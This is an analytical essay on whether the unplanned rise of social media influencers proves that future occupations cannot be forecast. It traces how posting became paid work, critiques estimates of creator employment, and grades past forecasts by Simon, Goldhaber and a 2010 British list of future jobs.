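# Unforeseen occupations: what the rise of social media influencers shows about forecasting future jobs

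## What counts as a new occupation, and what counts as predicting one

A social media influencer is someone whom others, usually advertisers, pay to reach and persuade an audience on social media. Influencers are a subset of creators, who earn money from content they publish online whether or not they promote products. None of the platforms influencers now use existed in 1995, and few people then expected posting on a social network to become paid work. Influencers are now a stock example in arguments about the future of employment, cited as evidence that nobody can foresee the jobs of the 2040s because nobody foresaw this one.

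Published versions of the argument differ in what they treat as new or unforeseen. The business writer Marr (2021), in *16 Amazing (And Super Popular) Jobs We Could Not Have Imagined*, claimed that in 2000 nobody would have understood talk of a career as a drone pilot or social media manager. The magazine Fortune (2016) listed app developer, social media director and Uber driver among titles that had not existed ten years earlier, and expected the next two decades to bring positions "that we can barely imagine now". The World Economic Forum's *Why there will be plenty of jobs in the future* (2024) argued that economists twenty years earlier probably would not have predicted 800,000 personal trainers in the United States. Marr's claim is about whether people could have understood a job at all, Fortune's is about whether a title existed, and the Forum's is about how many people would do a job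 that was already familiar.

Two terms in the argument are ambiguous. A "new job" may be work that nobody did before, or work that people already did but had no name for. "Foreseeing" it may mean naming it, describing it, or only expecting that some unfamiliar work would appear.

### Tasks, titles and occupations

A task is a single activity within a job, such as editing a video. The International Labour Office (2007), in the resolution that set up the current international list of occupations, defined a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, including in self-employment, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. A job title is what a worker or employer calls a job, and titles far outnumber occupations. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of some 30,000 titles, which its staff use to sort survey answers into several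 hundred occupations.

Job titles can change while the work stays the same. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) searched eight decades of the Census index for new work and excluded "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already there. It looked for titles that added a specialization, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement.

Employment statistics require a fixed list of occupations, called an occupational classification. In the United States, federal agencies must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) when they publish figures about occupations. The SOC covers all work for pay or profit. Agencies classify workers by their duties rather than their job titles, so two people with the same title can belong to different occupations, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains.

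The SOC has residual "All Other" categories, with codes ending in 9, for workers whose activities match none of the named occupations in a group. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives bail bondsmen and executors of estates as examples of "Financial Specialists, All Other", though the two have little in common beyond lacking their own codes.

Influencers seem to sit in a residual category too. In April 2026 the US Treasury published a final rule on a tax deduction for tips. Its list of tipped occupations in the Federal Register (2026) includes "Digital Content Creators", with "social media influencer" as an example, under the related SOC code 27-2099, which it also gives for comedians, clowns, magicians and street performers. The match is loose, as a note to an earlier draft, the Treasury Department's *Occupations That Customarily and Regularly Received Tips* (2025), describes the related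 code only as the one that "most closely correlates". In 2023 an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics told the Washington Post that creators could count as public relations specialists or as independent artists, writers and performers, according to Tubefilter's *The creator economy is a $250 billion business* (2023). Official employment tables therefore have no separate line for influencers against which to check an old forecast.

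### Three kinds of newness

Occasionally people start doing work that nobody did before. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census. "Airplane designer" entered the Census index in 1950, by which time enough people held the title to justify an entry.

More often, an old trade acquires new expertise. "Solar photovoltaic electrician" entered the index in 2018. Electricians had wired buildings for over a century, but the equipment changed, and so did the knowledge needed to install it.

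A new title can also describe an old activity that has become more common. "Technician, fingernail" first appeared in the 2000 index and "Sommelier" in 2010, though people tended nails and chose wine for diners long before. Autor and colleagues explain that such specialists had been too rare to list separately from a generic title like restaurant server. An occupation with its own title in one list may still not have one in another. The Treasury Department draft, for example, puts sommeliers under bartenders.

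Autor and colleagues judge that new work often comes from fresh expertise or a niche that has grown, "rather than a fundamentally new human endeavor", and they treat the Wrights as an exception. This weakens some of the popular examples, such as Marr's drone pilot. The Census index had listed "Controller, remotely piloted vehicle" since its 1980 edition. Marr thought the job would have baffled people in 2000, and most may well have been baffled, but a forecaster who looked could have found somebody doing it.

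The central transaction in an influencer's work, using a well-known person's endorsement to sell a product, is old. The potter Josiah Wedgwood used royal endorsement to sell china in the eighteenth century, and in 1882 Lillie Langtry, a London socialite and actress, became the face of Pears soap. Newspaper columnists made a living from readers who came back for one person's voice, opinions and domestic troubles. The influencer's job differs somewhat from both, because an influencer builds the audience, makes the material and sells the endorsement, often alone. Langtry was already famous when the soap company came to her, and a columnist had a newspaper to print and deliver the column and sell the advertisements beside it.

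That makes influencing mostly an old activity that grew, with some new expertise added (filming for a phone screen, reading audience statistics, keeping up with how a platform ranks posts). If we called it wholly new because nobody in 1995 made short videos for a ranking algorithm, we would have to say the same of the solar electrician's work and almost every other job that involves a recent tool. The word "new" would then not distinguish the aeroplane designer's job from the rest.

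The classification matters because each kind of new occupation poses a different forecasting problem. If a niche already exists, a forecaster can study the people working in it but has to guess how much their numbers will grow, whereas an activity that does not exist yet has no practitioners to study.

### Four levels of forecast

Forecasts also differ in how much they specify. Here are four sentences that somebody might have written about influencers in 1995. All are invented.

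| Level | A sentence from 1995 | What it would take to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "By 2020 people will work as 'influencers'." | The title is in use |
| Activity | "By 2020 some people will live on fees from advertisers for recommending goods to an audience that follows them over a computer network." | People do this for a living, under any title |
| Broad group | "By 2020 a larger share of Americans will work in entertainment, media and marketing." | The share for the whole group rises |
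| Amount | "By 2020 one American worker in ten will hold a job whose title is not in today's Census index." | Total employment in new titles reaches the figure |

The name of a new occupation is the hardest part to predict and the least valuable. A writer who described the activity correctly but called the workers "net endorsers" would have told a student or an advertiser nearly everything useful. A forecast about the broad occupational group can succeed for reasons unrelated to influencers, such as cable television hiring more people. A forecast of the amount of work matters mainly to someone worried about mass unemployment and would not help anybody choose a course of study.

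The claim that nobody foresaw influencers is very plausible if it refers to the name. Whether anyone foresaw the activity depends on what people wrote in the 1990s, and a single clear description from that time would show that someone did. The claim has no bearing on the two lower rows of the table.

Yet people who use the example tend to draw conclusions from it about those rows. The World Economic Forum article cites jobs that economists would not have predicted and concludes that there will be plenty of jobs, which is itself a forecast of amount. *Can We Predict the Jobs and Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, urges humility about which jobs and skills are coming, but says people will keep creating new ones because human wants are infinite. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, dismisses attempts to score occupations for their exposure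 to AI as predicting "something that cannot be predicted", but accepts in the same passage that AI is bound to destroy some jobs and create others.

It is consistent to be sceptical about predictions of particular jobs and confident about the total amount of future work. An actuary can be sure roughly how many people will die next year without knowing which ones, but that confidence is based on mortality tables. Confidence about the total amount of work needs its own evidence, and a list of surprising job titles is not enough.

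### Dates and numbers

A forecast also needs a date. "People will earn a living by recommending things online" would have been false of 1996 and true of 2020, and without a date it could never have been proved wrong. The popular versions of the argument mostly look back ten or twenty years, but official recognition can take longer. The index entry for airplane designers came forty years after the Wrights' "Inventor, aeroplane". So a twenty-year forecast may be right or wrong depending on whether an occupation begins when the first person earns money from it, when the title becomes common, or when a government agency records it.

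Predicting that an occupation will exist is different from predicting how many people it will employ. The 800,000 personal trainers are a surprise only in their number, since the occupation was already well known in 2004. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between titles that appear in the Census index for the first time and extra employment in established ones. They find that jobs with new titles pay better and attract younger and more educated workers.

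A forecaster can identify an occupation correctly and still misjudge how many people will work in it. Influencers were already well known in advertising by 2020. A study for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, estimated that the United States had 200,000 full-time-equivalent creator jobs that year and 1.5 million in 2024, according to Axios' *Digital creator jobs jump 7.5x since pandemic* (2025). Someone who knew the occupation's name and activity in 2020, and assumed steady growth of 20 percent a year, would have expected about 415,000 jobs in 2024.

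Those figures deserve some suspicion because they depend heavily on who counts as a creator. Tubefilter reported that YouTube's part of the creator economy alone supported 425,000 full-time-equivalent American jobs in 2021, more than twice the Bureau's total for all creators a year earlier. Growth that fast is possible, but the two estimates more likely cover different people. The survey behind the Creative Class Group's *The Creator Revolution* counts anyone who shares original content and has at least 1,000 followers on one platform, which includes many people who earn nothing from it. A forecast of the number of creators means little unless it defines who is being counted.

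### What evidence there is

Dated predictions are the natural place to look for foresight at the activity level. One good description from the 1990s would show that somebody foresaw paid online endorsement, but not that such foresight is common. Finding out how common it is requires scoring whole lists of predictions, including the misses, because people tend to remember and quote the hits.

Official employment projections are better for checking numerical accuracy. They have fixed horizons and cover the whole economy, so a reader can compare them with outcomes and with a simple benchmark, such as assuming that each occupation keeps its present share of employment. But a reader cannot use them to test whether anyone foresaw an occupation that was missing from the list of occupations when the projection was made. The same is true of current Metaculus forecasts that use existing SOC codes.

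Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940, a figure they infer from the proportion of titles that are new. A later and more direct count, which the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative summarizes, is based on what workers wrote on survey forms. It finds that 18 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The two figures do not contradict each other, because their starting dates and methods differ. They suggest that new work has long been a large part of the economy, even though nobody could have listed the titles in advance. It is uncertain whether AI will leave that pattern intact, since past technologies left many tasks that only people could do, and AI might not.

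Experiments can test whether people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out for them. Field studies and job advertisements can show how early the tasks of a future occupation become visible, and so how much warning a careful observer might have had. Survey responses sometimes provide similar warning. American federal surveys do not ask directly about work through apps and websites, so in *Counting the Hustle*, Gayfield and Laughlin (2023) searched workers' own descriptions of their jobs for phrases that suggested such work. They found 490,000 platform workers in 2021, up from 367,000 in 2018, spread across occupations whose names did not indicate platform work.

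## How posting on social media became paid work

To make a living from posting on social media, people needed a free way to publish, someone willing to pay them, a way to measure their audience and an agent to arrange deals. All of these existed by about 2011, and most of the people who supplied them did so for other purposes.

The fullest account is Hund (2019), *The Influencer Industry*, a doctoral dissertation that later became a book. She interviewed 28 influencers, marketers and brand executives between 2015 and 2018 and collected more than 2,000 press articles. Her interviewees had all already found work in the industry when she met them, so they were recalling its early days as people for whom it had turned out fairly well. Announcements and news reports written at the time are better evidence of what people expected.

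### Free tools and the first payments

In the 1990s, people who wanted to address strangers online sent email newsletters or built their own web pages. Blogger (1999) and WordPress (2003) let people with no technical training publish text and pictures for free. Political bloggers showed that amateurs could influence the news when a few of them helped push scandals about Bill Clinton and Senator Trent Lott into the mainstream media.

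That influence brought in little income, and observers discussed it as influence rather than as a way to earn money. In February 2006 the fashion trade paper Women's Wear Daily reported that bloggers had turned up in force at New York Fashion Week. According to Hund, the coverage expressed puzzlement that outsiders had become voices of authority and repeated the stereotype of the blogger as a lonely person in a bedroom. Michael Goldhaber had already argued in 1997 that attention would be the scarce good on the internet, that seeking it would become a core activity there, and that the internet would turn into a "star system". He forecast the contest for attention well but left open who would pay the winners.

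The first payments were small and automatic. Affiliate schemes such as Amazon's, which are nearly as old as the commercial web, pay a site owner a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. Google's AdSense, which opened in 2003, let the owners of small sites earn money from ordinary advertising. They pasted in some code, and Google chose the advertisements and shared the revenue with them. Before then, a site needed somebody to sell its advertising space, which few hobbyists could manage.

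Video sites followed within a few years. Revver announced in October 2005 that it would split advertising revenue evenly with independent producers, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Will Share Revenue With Top Producers*. Late in 2006 a rival, Metacafe, began paying $5 for every 1,000 views. At that rate a producer needed eight million views a year to earn $40,000, so almost no one could make a career of it.

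In May 2007 YouTube extended revenue sharing to a handful of its most popular users, among them Smosh and LisaNova. Until then it had reserved such deals for professional partners such as production houses, universities and video game companies. On 10 December it opened the scheme to applications, and YouTube's *Partner Programme Expands* (2007) described the pilot as a way for popular creators to earn money from their videos. The next day, Corbin (2007) reported in *YouTube* that partners received most of the proceeds. By then the company had added just over 100 applicants.

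The two announcements are useful because they were written without hindsight. YouTube plainly expected some users to make money, but it presented the money as a reward to enthusiasts for doing more of what they already did. It spoke of rewarding "our most dedicated community members" and hoped the payments would bring in more original videos. Neither announcement mentions jobs or careers.

### The financial crisis and the middlemen

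After 2008, many trained people had spare time. Kate, a 24-year-old designer, told Hund that she started a blog because the downturn had left her with too little to do at her full-time job. Others had gone into public relations or magazines just as hiring collapsed. Hund argues that this surplus of creative workers shaped the new industry and sped up its growth.

The argument is plausible, at least for fashion and design, but 28 interviews with people who stayed in the industry can't show how much difference the crisis made. YouTube had started paying users more than a year before the crisis was at its worst, and Women's Wear Daily had noticed the bloggers even earlier.

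Kate hoped the blog would bring her freelance design projects, so she was posting to promote her work in an occupation that already existed. When a marketing firm later offered her money to post on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, her reaction was "oh, you can get paid?" The offer surprised her even though she was a professional with an audience, working in the field where the new occupation was forming.

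The firm that approached her was one of many marketing companies that connected bloggers with advertisers, and these companies multiplied between roughly 2007 and 2011. Some ran searchable databases, in which a maker of cheap office clothes could look up "workwear" and "budget" and get a list of suitable bloggers. Others, such as Digital Brand Architects, had fewer clients and represented them as a Hollywood agent would, finding deals, negotiating fees and giving career advice.

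In October 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, revised its guides on endorsements in advertising for the first time since 1980. The revision extended to blogs the old principle that an endorser must disclose any connection to the seller that readers would not expect, including a free gift. In one of the Commission's examples, a college student known as an expert on video games receives a free console from the manufacturer and reviews it on his blog. Another example involves a service that matches advertisers with bloggers.

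The guides set out the terms on which brands could pay bloggers, which probably made cautious companies more willing to do it. They also show how much officials had foreseen. The Commission had seen both paid endorsements and middlemen, but it imagined the blogger as a student with a free console, not as someone who blogged for a living.

By 2011 some well-informed people clearly expected blogging to provide careers. Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest, was signing fashion bloggers that year. Agents earn commission on their clients' fees, so signing the bloggers meant the agency expected those fees to justify its time. In the same year Amber Venz, a fashion blogger in Dallas, and her partner Baxter Box launched RewardStyle, which paid bloggers a commission on sales through their links, so they didn't have to find an agent or talk to a brand.

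### Counting followers

Advertisers could judge a magazine by its circulation figures, but a blogger's influence was harder to price. Klout, launched in 2008, tried to give every social media user an influence score based on their follower count, shares and friends' scores. Brands offered free goods to people with high scores. Critics attacked Klout's methods, and the service closed in 2018, but Hund credits it with spreading the idea that ordinary people could profit from their followings.

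Instagram, which launched in 2010, supplied numbers that advertisers found easier to use. Smartphone ownership in the United States rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 77 percent in 2017, and audiences moved from blogs to phone apps, where each post shows a public count of likes and comments. Marketers came to focus most on engagement, the rate at which followers click, like or comment. This let them compare thousands of people without reading their posts.

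The measurements were precise, but companies disagreed about how many followers an influencer needed. One agency told Hund that it considered nobody with fewer than 50,000. A director at a large marketing platform put the minimum at 10,000, and the head of the influencer division at Hearst's digital magazines put it at 100,000. There was hardly a market price for the work, either. The Hearst executive recalled setting aside $10,000 for a woman who then asked for $2,500.

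The name "influencer" came late to this work. Marketers had long used the language of influence to describe neighbours and colleagues whose advice others took seriously and who weren't paid for it. In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld popularized the idea that messages from the mass media reach most people through better-informed acquaintances. In 2003 Ed Keller and Jon Berry published *The Influentials*, about the one American in ten who tells the other nine what to buy. "Influencer" displaced "blogger" in the early 2010s, mainly because people now posted on several platforms instead of centring their work on a blog. Women's Wear Daily called 2015 the "year of the influencer".

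In 2003, Keller and Berry used a term close to "influencer", but they were not describing the occupation it now names. YouTube began paying video makers in 2007, before their work had a settled name.

Large budgets arrived at about the same time as the name. The research firm eMarketer estimated that influencer marketing on Instagram alone brought in more than $570 million in 2016. Brands supervised posts more closely as fees rose. An executive at Digital Brand Architects told Hund that older bloggers resented having to submit posts for approval, but noted that a brand might now be paying them six figures instead of $2,500.

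By 2017, ten years after YouTube's first payments, popular expectations of social media careers were too high. In an interview with Gershon (2017), *Brooke Duffy on her new book*, the communication scholar Brooke Erin Duffy said that she came across articles hyping social media "dream jobs" almost every day. According to Sujon's review of her book, Duffy had interviewed more than 50 young women and done fieldwork at events that included fashion blogging "boot camps". In *(Not) Getting Paid to Do What You Love*, first published in 2017, Duffy (2022) found a handful of lucrative careers and a much larger group of women whose "passion projects" amounted to free work for brands.

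### Where the money comes from

Influencers can earn money from several sources. Advertisers pay a fee for a sponsored post. Retailers pay a commission on sales made through affiliate links. Platforms pass on part of what they earn from advertisements shown beside a video. Followers buy subscriptions and merchandise or give tips.

The platform's cut varies widely. The media analyst Doug Shapiro estimates that creators keep all the money from brand deals, because the advertiser pays them directly, while people who make games for Apple's and Google's app stores or similar platforms keep only 5 to 10 percent of the revenue.

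The table shows a year's income for an invented fashion creator with 150,000 Instagram followers and a small YouTube channel. The fee per sponsored post is the bottom of the range that one agency quoted to Hund in 2015 for a creator with that many followers. The other rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Source | Who pays | Calculation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored posts | Advertisers | 12 posts at $2,500 | $30,000 |
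| Affiliate links | Retailers | 10% of $80,000 in sales | $8,000 |
| Video advertising | YouTube, out of advertisers' money | 1 million views at $3 per 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Subscriptions | Followers | 50 people at $5 a month | $3,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$44,000** |

Suppose the influencer's agent takes a fifth of her sponsorship money and she spends $8,000 on a photographer and equipment. She is left with $30,000 before tax and has no employer to provide health insurance or a pension. Over two-thirds of her revenue depends on a dozen decisions by marketing departments. If brands halve their spending next year, her revenue falls by about a third, even if her audience keeps growing.

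Her reliance on sponsors is typical of creators with large followings. In the survey by the Creative Class Group, 60 percent of American creators with at least 100,000 followers earned money from sponsored content, making it their most common source of income. Among creators of all sizes in 20 countries, the most common source was advertising placed by the platform, from which only 28 percent earned anything.

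### How many jobs

Deighton and Kornfeld (2025) report in *Measuring the Digital Economy* that full-time-equivalent creator jobs rose from 200,000 to 1.5 million. John Deighton is an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, and Leora Kornfeld is a media consultant. Their appendix contains the short calculation behind the 1.5 million figure.

They began with an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that the world has 50 million creators, of whom 4 percent, or about 2 million, earn more than $100,000 a year. They assumed that half the global market is American, which gives 1 million high earners in the United States. At $100,000 each, those people take in $100 billion. Deighton and Kornfeld then divided by the average American wage, $66,622:

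$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \$100{,}000}{\$66{,}622} \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

The number of full-time equivalents here is the number of people whom creators' income could support at the average wage. The hypothetical fashion creator, with $44,000 in revenue, counts as 0.66 of a job however many hours she works. A star who takes in $6.7 million counts as about 100 jobs. That may be fair if he employs 100 people, but it is very misleading if he works with only one other person.

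Readers have still treated the 1.5 million job equivalents in Deighton and Kornfeld's calculation as a head count. Communicate Online's *International Creator Day* reported that the American Influencer Council, a trade body, compared that figure with the Creative Class Group's 39 million American creators and concluded that 3.9 percent of creators work full-time and can support themselves. The comparison mixes two studies that define creators differently. It also miscounts the people, because the 1.5 million job equivalents represent about 1 million high earners.

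Two of the inputs are weak. Deighton and Kornfeld acknowledge that Goldman Sachs gave no method for its estimate. The American share of the market is an assumption, and the job total is directly proportional to it. If the United States had a third of the world's high earners instead of half, the total would be 1 million jobs. Shapiro separately added up creators' revenue platform by platform and reached the same worldwide total as Goldman Sachs, $250 billion. His result supports the global figure, although he counts musicians on streaming services and makers of video games as creators. It does not reduce the uncertainty about the American share.

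The industry's growth rate is less certain than its size. Deighton and Kornfeld drew on four other studies to estimate that American creators earned about $11 billion in 2020, equivalent to 200,000 people on that year's average wage of $55,000. The rise from $11 billion to $100 billion in four years could mean that the industry boomed, that the first figure was too low, or both. They raise this problem and turn to other research to settle it, but a second estimate of the industry's size in 2023 can't establish how big it was in 2020. The number of creators surely grew in those years, but the estimated 7.5-fold increase is partly due to the change in sources.

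The Interactive Advertising Bureau, which commissioned the study, represents companies that sell online advertising, and Amazon, Google and Meta helped to pay for the work. The report includes a statement that neither the Bureau nor the sponsors influenced the findings. A vice president of the Bureau told Axios that it commissions the research to educate legislators, and the authors divide the digital economy's jobs among all 435 congressional districts. Everyone who paid for the study benefits from a large number, which does not prove that the number is wrong but is a good reason to check the inputs.

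Deighton and Kornfeld also applied their method to the Creative Class Group's survey, which Meta commissioned. From the income ranges creators reported, they inferred total American earnings of $555 billion, but they set the result aside because the sample was not representative. The Creative Class Group itself puts creators' direct economic impact in the United States at $29 billion. "Direct economic impact" may not mean quite the same thing as earnings, but dividing both sums by the same wage gives results that differ by a factor of about 19.

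| Basis of the estimate | Year | US figure |
|---|---|---|
| People who share original content and have 1,000 followers | 2023 | 38.7 million people |
| Earnings that Deighton and Kornfeld infer from that survey, divided by $66,622 | 2023 | over 8 million job equivalents |
| Deighton and Kornfeld's preferred estimate | 2024 | 1.5 million job equivalents |
| The Creative Class Group's $29 billion, divided by $66,622 | 2023 | about 435,000 job equivalents |

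Jobs can also be counted by hours. For *YouTube's Creator Economy Impact* (2026), Oxford Economics asked creators how long they spend on YouTube each week and treated 35 hours as one full-time job, leaving out anyone who spends less than eight. Someone who works 35 hours a week on videos and earns $5,000 a year counts as one job by this method and 0.08 of a job by Deighton and Kornfeld's. Hours are closer to what most people mean by a job, but this method can count an unpaid apprenticeship as employment. The sample is also a problem, because YouTube sent the questionnaire to its own creators, and those who answered may well be more committed than the rest.

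Creators have no official occupational code, so government surveys can't establish how many jobs there are. The total income of American creators is probably equivalent to between several hundred thousand and 2 million jobs, and influencers account for an unknown part of that.

### Who earns it

The evidence on how the money is divided is more consistent. In the Creative Class Group's survey of 20 countries, almost 40 percent of creators reported no revenue, and half earned less than $1,000 a year. Seven percent made $50,000 or more. Over half of the creators had another full-time job. The survey covered only people with at least 1,000 followers, so a survey of everyone who has tried would show lower earnings.

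A large audience helps creators earn money but doesn't guarantee an income. According to Deighton and Kornfeld's reading of the survey, 19 percent of American creators with more than 100,000 followers earned over $100,000, and 12 percent earned nothing. These percentages are rough because the group included only about 200 people recruited specially for their large followings.

Goldman Sachs's figures imply something similar worldwide. If the 2 million professionals earn $110,000 each, as Deighton and Kornfeld suppose for illustration, they take $220 billion of the $250 billion total, leaving the other 48 million creators with an average of $625 a year.

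RewardStyle's early sales figures provide a check that doesn't rely on a survey. In 2013 its 14,000 or so publishers, mostly individual bloggers, generated $155 million in sales for retailers, an average of roughly $11,000 each. Even at a generous commission of 20 percent, the average publisher would have received about $2,200. Since the publishers also included magazines such as Vogue, the typical blogger presumably got less.

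Some companies pay people in goods to promote their products. A marketing director at a fashion brand told Hund that four tiers of people promoted its clothes. The lowest tier was ordinary customers who liked the brand, whom it invited to a showroom and gave clothes, with "no dollars exchanged". Duffy calls this kind of effort "aspirational labor", in which people post as if they already had the job, in the hope of getting it. Anyone forecasting employment for influencers would have to decide whether to count these people.

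### How much one case can prove

The influencer shows that a sizeable occupation can appear within about fifteen years without anyone having planned it. The publisher of the book version of Hund's *The Influencer Industry* describes an impact "far beyond the dreams of its progenitors", and the documents from 2006 to 2009 support this. In them, the trade paper was puzzled about authority, YouTube wanted to reward loyal users, and the regulator considered the case of a student with a console.

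The degree of surprise also depends on when the forecaster was writing. In 1995, describing paid online endorsement would have taken real imagination. By the end of 2007, anyone could read on YouTube's blog that amateurs with large audiences were earning advertising money, and a forecaster only had to suppose that the practice would spread. Someone forecasting 2017 therefore had much better evidence to work from in 2007 than in 1997.

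A forecaster in 1995 would not have needed to foresee every step towards paid posting, from free blogging software to Instagram, because some steps could replace others. Video makers could live on YouTube's advertising payments without brand deals, and fashion bloggers lived on sponsors and affiliate links without a share of any platform's revenue. If Instagram had failed, advertisers would probably have paid people to post somewhere else. It was therefore easier to predict that people would be paid to post than to predict how it would happen. We can't tell how much easier, because we can't observe what would have happened without one of the steps.

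The rise of influencers also can't show how often new occupations appear unforeseen. People cite influencers because influencers surprised them, and an example chosen for being surprising can't be used to estimate how common surprises are. Other opportunities appeared in the same years and then disappeared. Someone who predicted in 2010 that people would live on the perks of a high Klout score would have been wrong, and nobody brings up that occupation in arguments about the future of work.

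## Published lists of future jobs, checked against what happened

We grade most predictions on a published list of future jobs by asking whether people now do the described work for a living and whether anybody was already doing it when the prediction came out. Listing a job that already existed may be sensible, but it takes observation rather than foresight.

### Simon's forecast for 1985

In 1960 the editors of a book on management asked Herbert Simon, a social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, whether machines would manage the corporation. He replied by describing the working life he expected in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the main passages.

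Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even when somebody else is better at everything. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A company then gains most by giving its computers the arithmetic, so it employs proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Simon thought people would keep their largest relative advantage in solving unfamiliar problems, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground.

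He therefore expected people to move into five kinds of work: small-scale manual tasks not worth automating, maintenance, management of whatever was not routine, design, and personal service. He added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

Langlois thinks the forecast held up remarkably well. Levy and Murnane call the essay "remarkably prescient" in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005). They had largely finished their own account of which tasks computers take over when they came across the essay, and they found many of their own ideas in it.

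This praise comes from economists whose theories resemble Simon's, and they did not check each of his five groups against employment in 1985. Levy and Murnane compared the occupations of American adults in 1969 and 1999 and found that the share in middle-paid jobs had fallen moderately. The result fits Simon's reasoning about routine work, but it covers a different period from his forecast. White-collar and service employment had also been growing for decades before 1960, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have got the direction right too.

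Simon's technical predictions in the same essay were wrong. He expected machines to be capable of any human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years", and thought it would be surprising if they did not match human problem-solving within ten years. His employment forecast was still right because it depended on what people would be *relatively* good at, not on how good machines would become.

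Simon's forecast was robust but vague. Levy and Murnane mention two jobs that appeared between 1969 and 1999, cell phone sales representative and internet installer. Both fit his picture, since one is sales and the other is hands-on technical work, but nobody could have predicted either from his essay. The broad groups also shift. According to the National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), work was changing within the usual categories in ways that blurred the lines between them.

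### Goldhaber and the attention economy

Michael Goldhaber wrote about the internet rather than employment, but he came closer to describing influencers than the people who compiled lists of future jobs. He drafted his best-known essays for a conference on the economics of digital information in January 1997. In EyeQuant's *In Conversation with Michael Goldhaber*, he dates the idea behind them to 1983 or 1984, several years before the web existed.

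He argued that attention would be the scarce good online because a person can give full attention to only about one other person at a time, and technology can do little to change that.

Goldhaber (1996), in *The Attention Economy and the Net*, also argued that people's desire for attention has no natural limit. A driver with one car gains little from a second, but one person could enjoy the attention of everyone on earth. Attention also accumulates, because people remember a star and come back for more. Stars can therefore disappear for years or bore their audiences several times in a row without losing them.

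An audience gives a speaker some power over what people do. In *The Attention Economy*, Goldhaber demonstrated this in his talk by mentioning panda bears and then asking everyone who had pictured one to raise a hand. A speaker can also direct that attention to someone else. If Goldhaber pointed out a friend in the room, everyone would look at the friend, and he observed that web links made passing attention on in this way almost automatic.

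This is close to a sponsored post, except that an influencer promotes a product, such as a brand of face cream, instead of a friend, and charges the manufacturer.

Goldhaber even described the way many influencers now address a camera. He argued that a good speaker gives each listener "illusory attention", a feeling that the speaker is attending to that listener's own needs, although the speaker would not recognise the listener three months later. He expected the web to let many stars keep in direct contact with their fans. He also expected most people who sought an audience to fail and to give more attention than they received, which is consistent with the surveys of creators' earnings.

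Goldhaber was wrong about money. In another essay, *Attention Shoppers*, he predicted that the flow of attention would first "anticipate the flow of money" and "eventually replace it altogether". The first half was a good forecast, since bloggers and video makers gathered audiences before anyone paid them. The second half was wrong. In *The value of openness in an attention economy*, Goldhaber (2006) still thought the pursuit of money might become largely irrelevant, but YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with its users the following year.

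*Economics is dead. Long live economics!*, a commentary in the next issue of the journal that carried Goldhaber's 1997 essay, credited him with a valuable idea about how people would trade online but disputed his view that the old economic concepts would lose their value. The critic was clearly right to dispute this, since influencers sell access to their audiences for ordinary money, at prices they negotiate with marketing departments. A reader in 1997 could in principle have combined Goldhaber's idea of an audience with his critic's idea of a market and arrived at something like paid endorsement by people with online followings, though this is much easier to do in hindsight.

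Goldhaber also left it unclear who the stars would be. His examples included Steven Spielberg, Martin Amis and Andy Warhol, who had become famous through films, novels and art. He did notice ordinary people confessing embarrassing things to appear on Oprah Winfrey's television show. Still, a reader in 1997 might well have pictured existing celebrities becoming more famous, rather than a 24-year-old designer with a blog.

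Later readers have given him generous credit. A column in the New York Beacon says he described "an ennui that didn't yet exist", which now feels familiar to people who make a living online. The quoted passage is about the relentless pressure to win a share of a limited supply of attention. Influencers do face that pressure, but actors looking for work in 1997 would have recognised it too.

Goldhaber deserves partial credit for foreseeing what influencers do. About ten years before YouTube paid its first users, he foresaw the audience, the effort to win it and the lopsided rewards. He did not describe advertisers paying for recommendations, and he set no date. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that nobody could have imagined influencers, though a student who read him in 1997 could not have planned a career on what he wrote.

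### The British list of 2010

In *The shape of jobs to come*, Talwar and Hancock (2010) named 110 jobs that might emerge or become more prominent by 2030. They worked at Fast Future, a British consultancy, and wrote the list for a government-funded campaign to interest the public in science. They arranged forecasts of scientific and technical advances on a timeline and asked what jobs each advance might bring. After consulting other futurists, they profiled twenty of the jobs and estimated when each might become a recognised profession, for example by having its own association.

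The table shows grades for nine of the twenty jobs, all with dates of 2020 or earlier. A job passes if people now do most of the work in the profile as a separate way of earning a living. Some of the grades are judgement calls.

| Job and forecast year | Does the job exist in 2026? | Had it begun by January 2010? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative vehicle developer, 2010 | Yes | Yes, electric cars were on sale |
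| Personal brander, 2010 | Yes | Yes, as a branch of publicity work |
| Waste data handler, 2010 | Yes | Yes, companies sold secure data disposal |
| Virtual clutter organiser, 2015 | Yes, on a small scale | Barely |
| Narrowcaster, 2010 | No, software tailors media to individuals | No |
| Time broker, 2010 | No, but community time banks exist | Time banks had, brokers had not |
| Avatar manager for pupils, 2015 | No, teachers supervise software as part of their job | No |
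| Social worker for users of social networks, 2015 | No, counsellors do this among other things | No |
| Body part maker, 2020 | No, nobody grows limbs to order | No |

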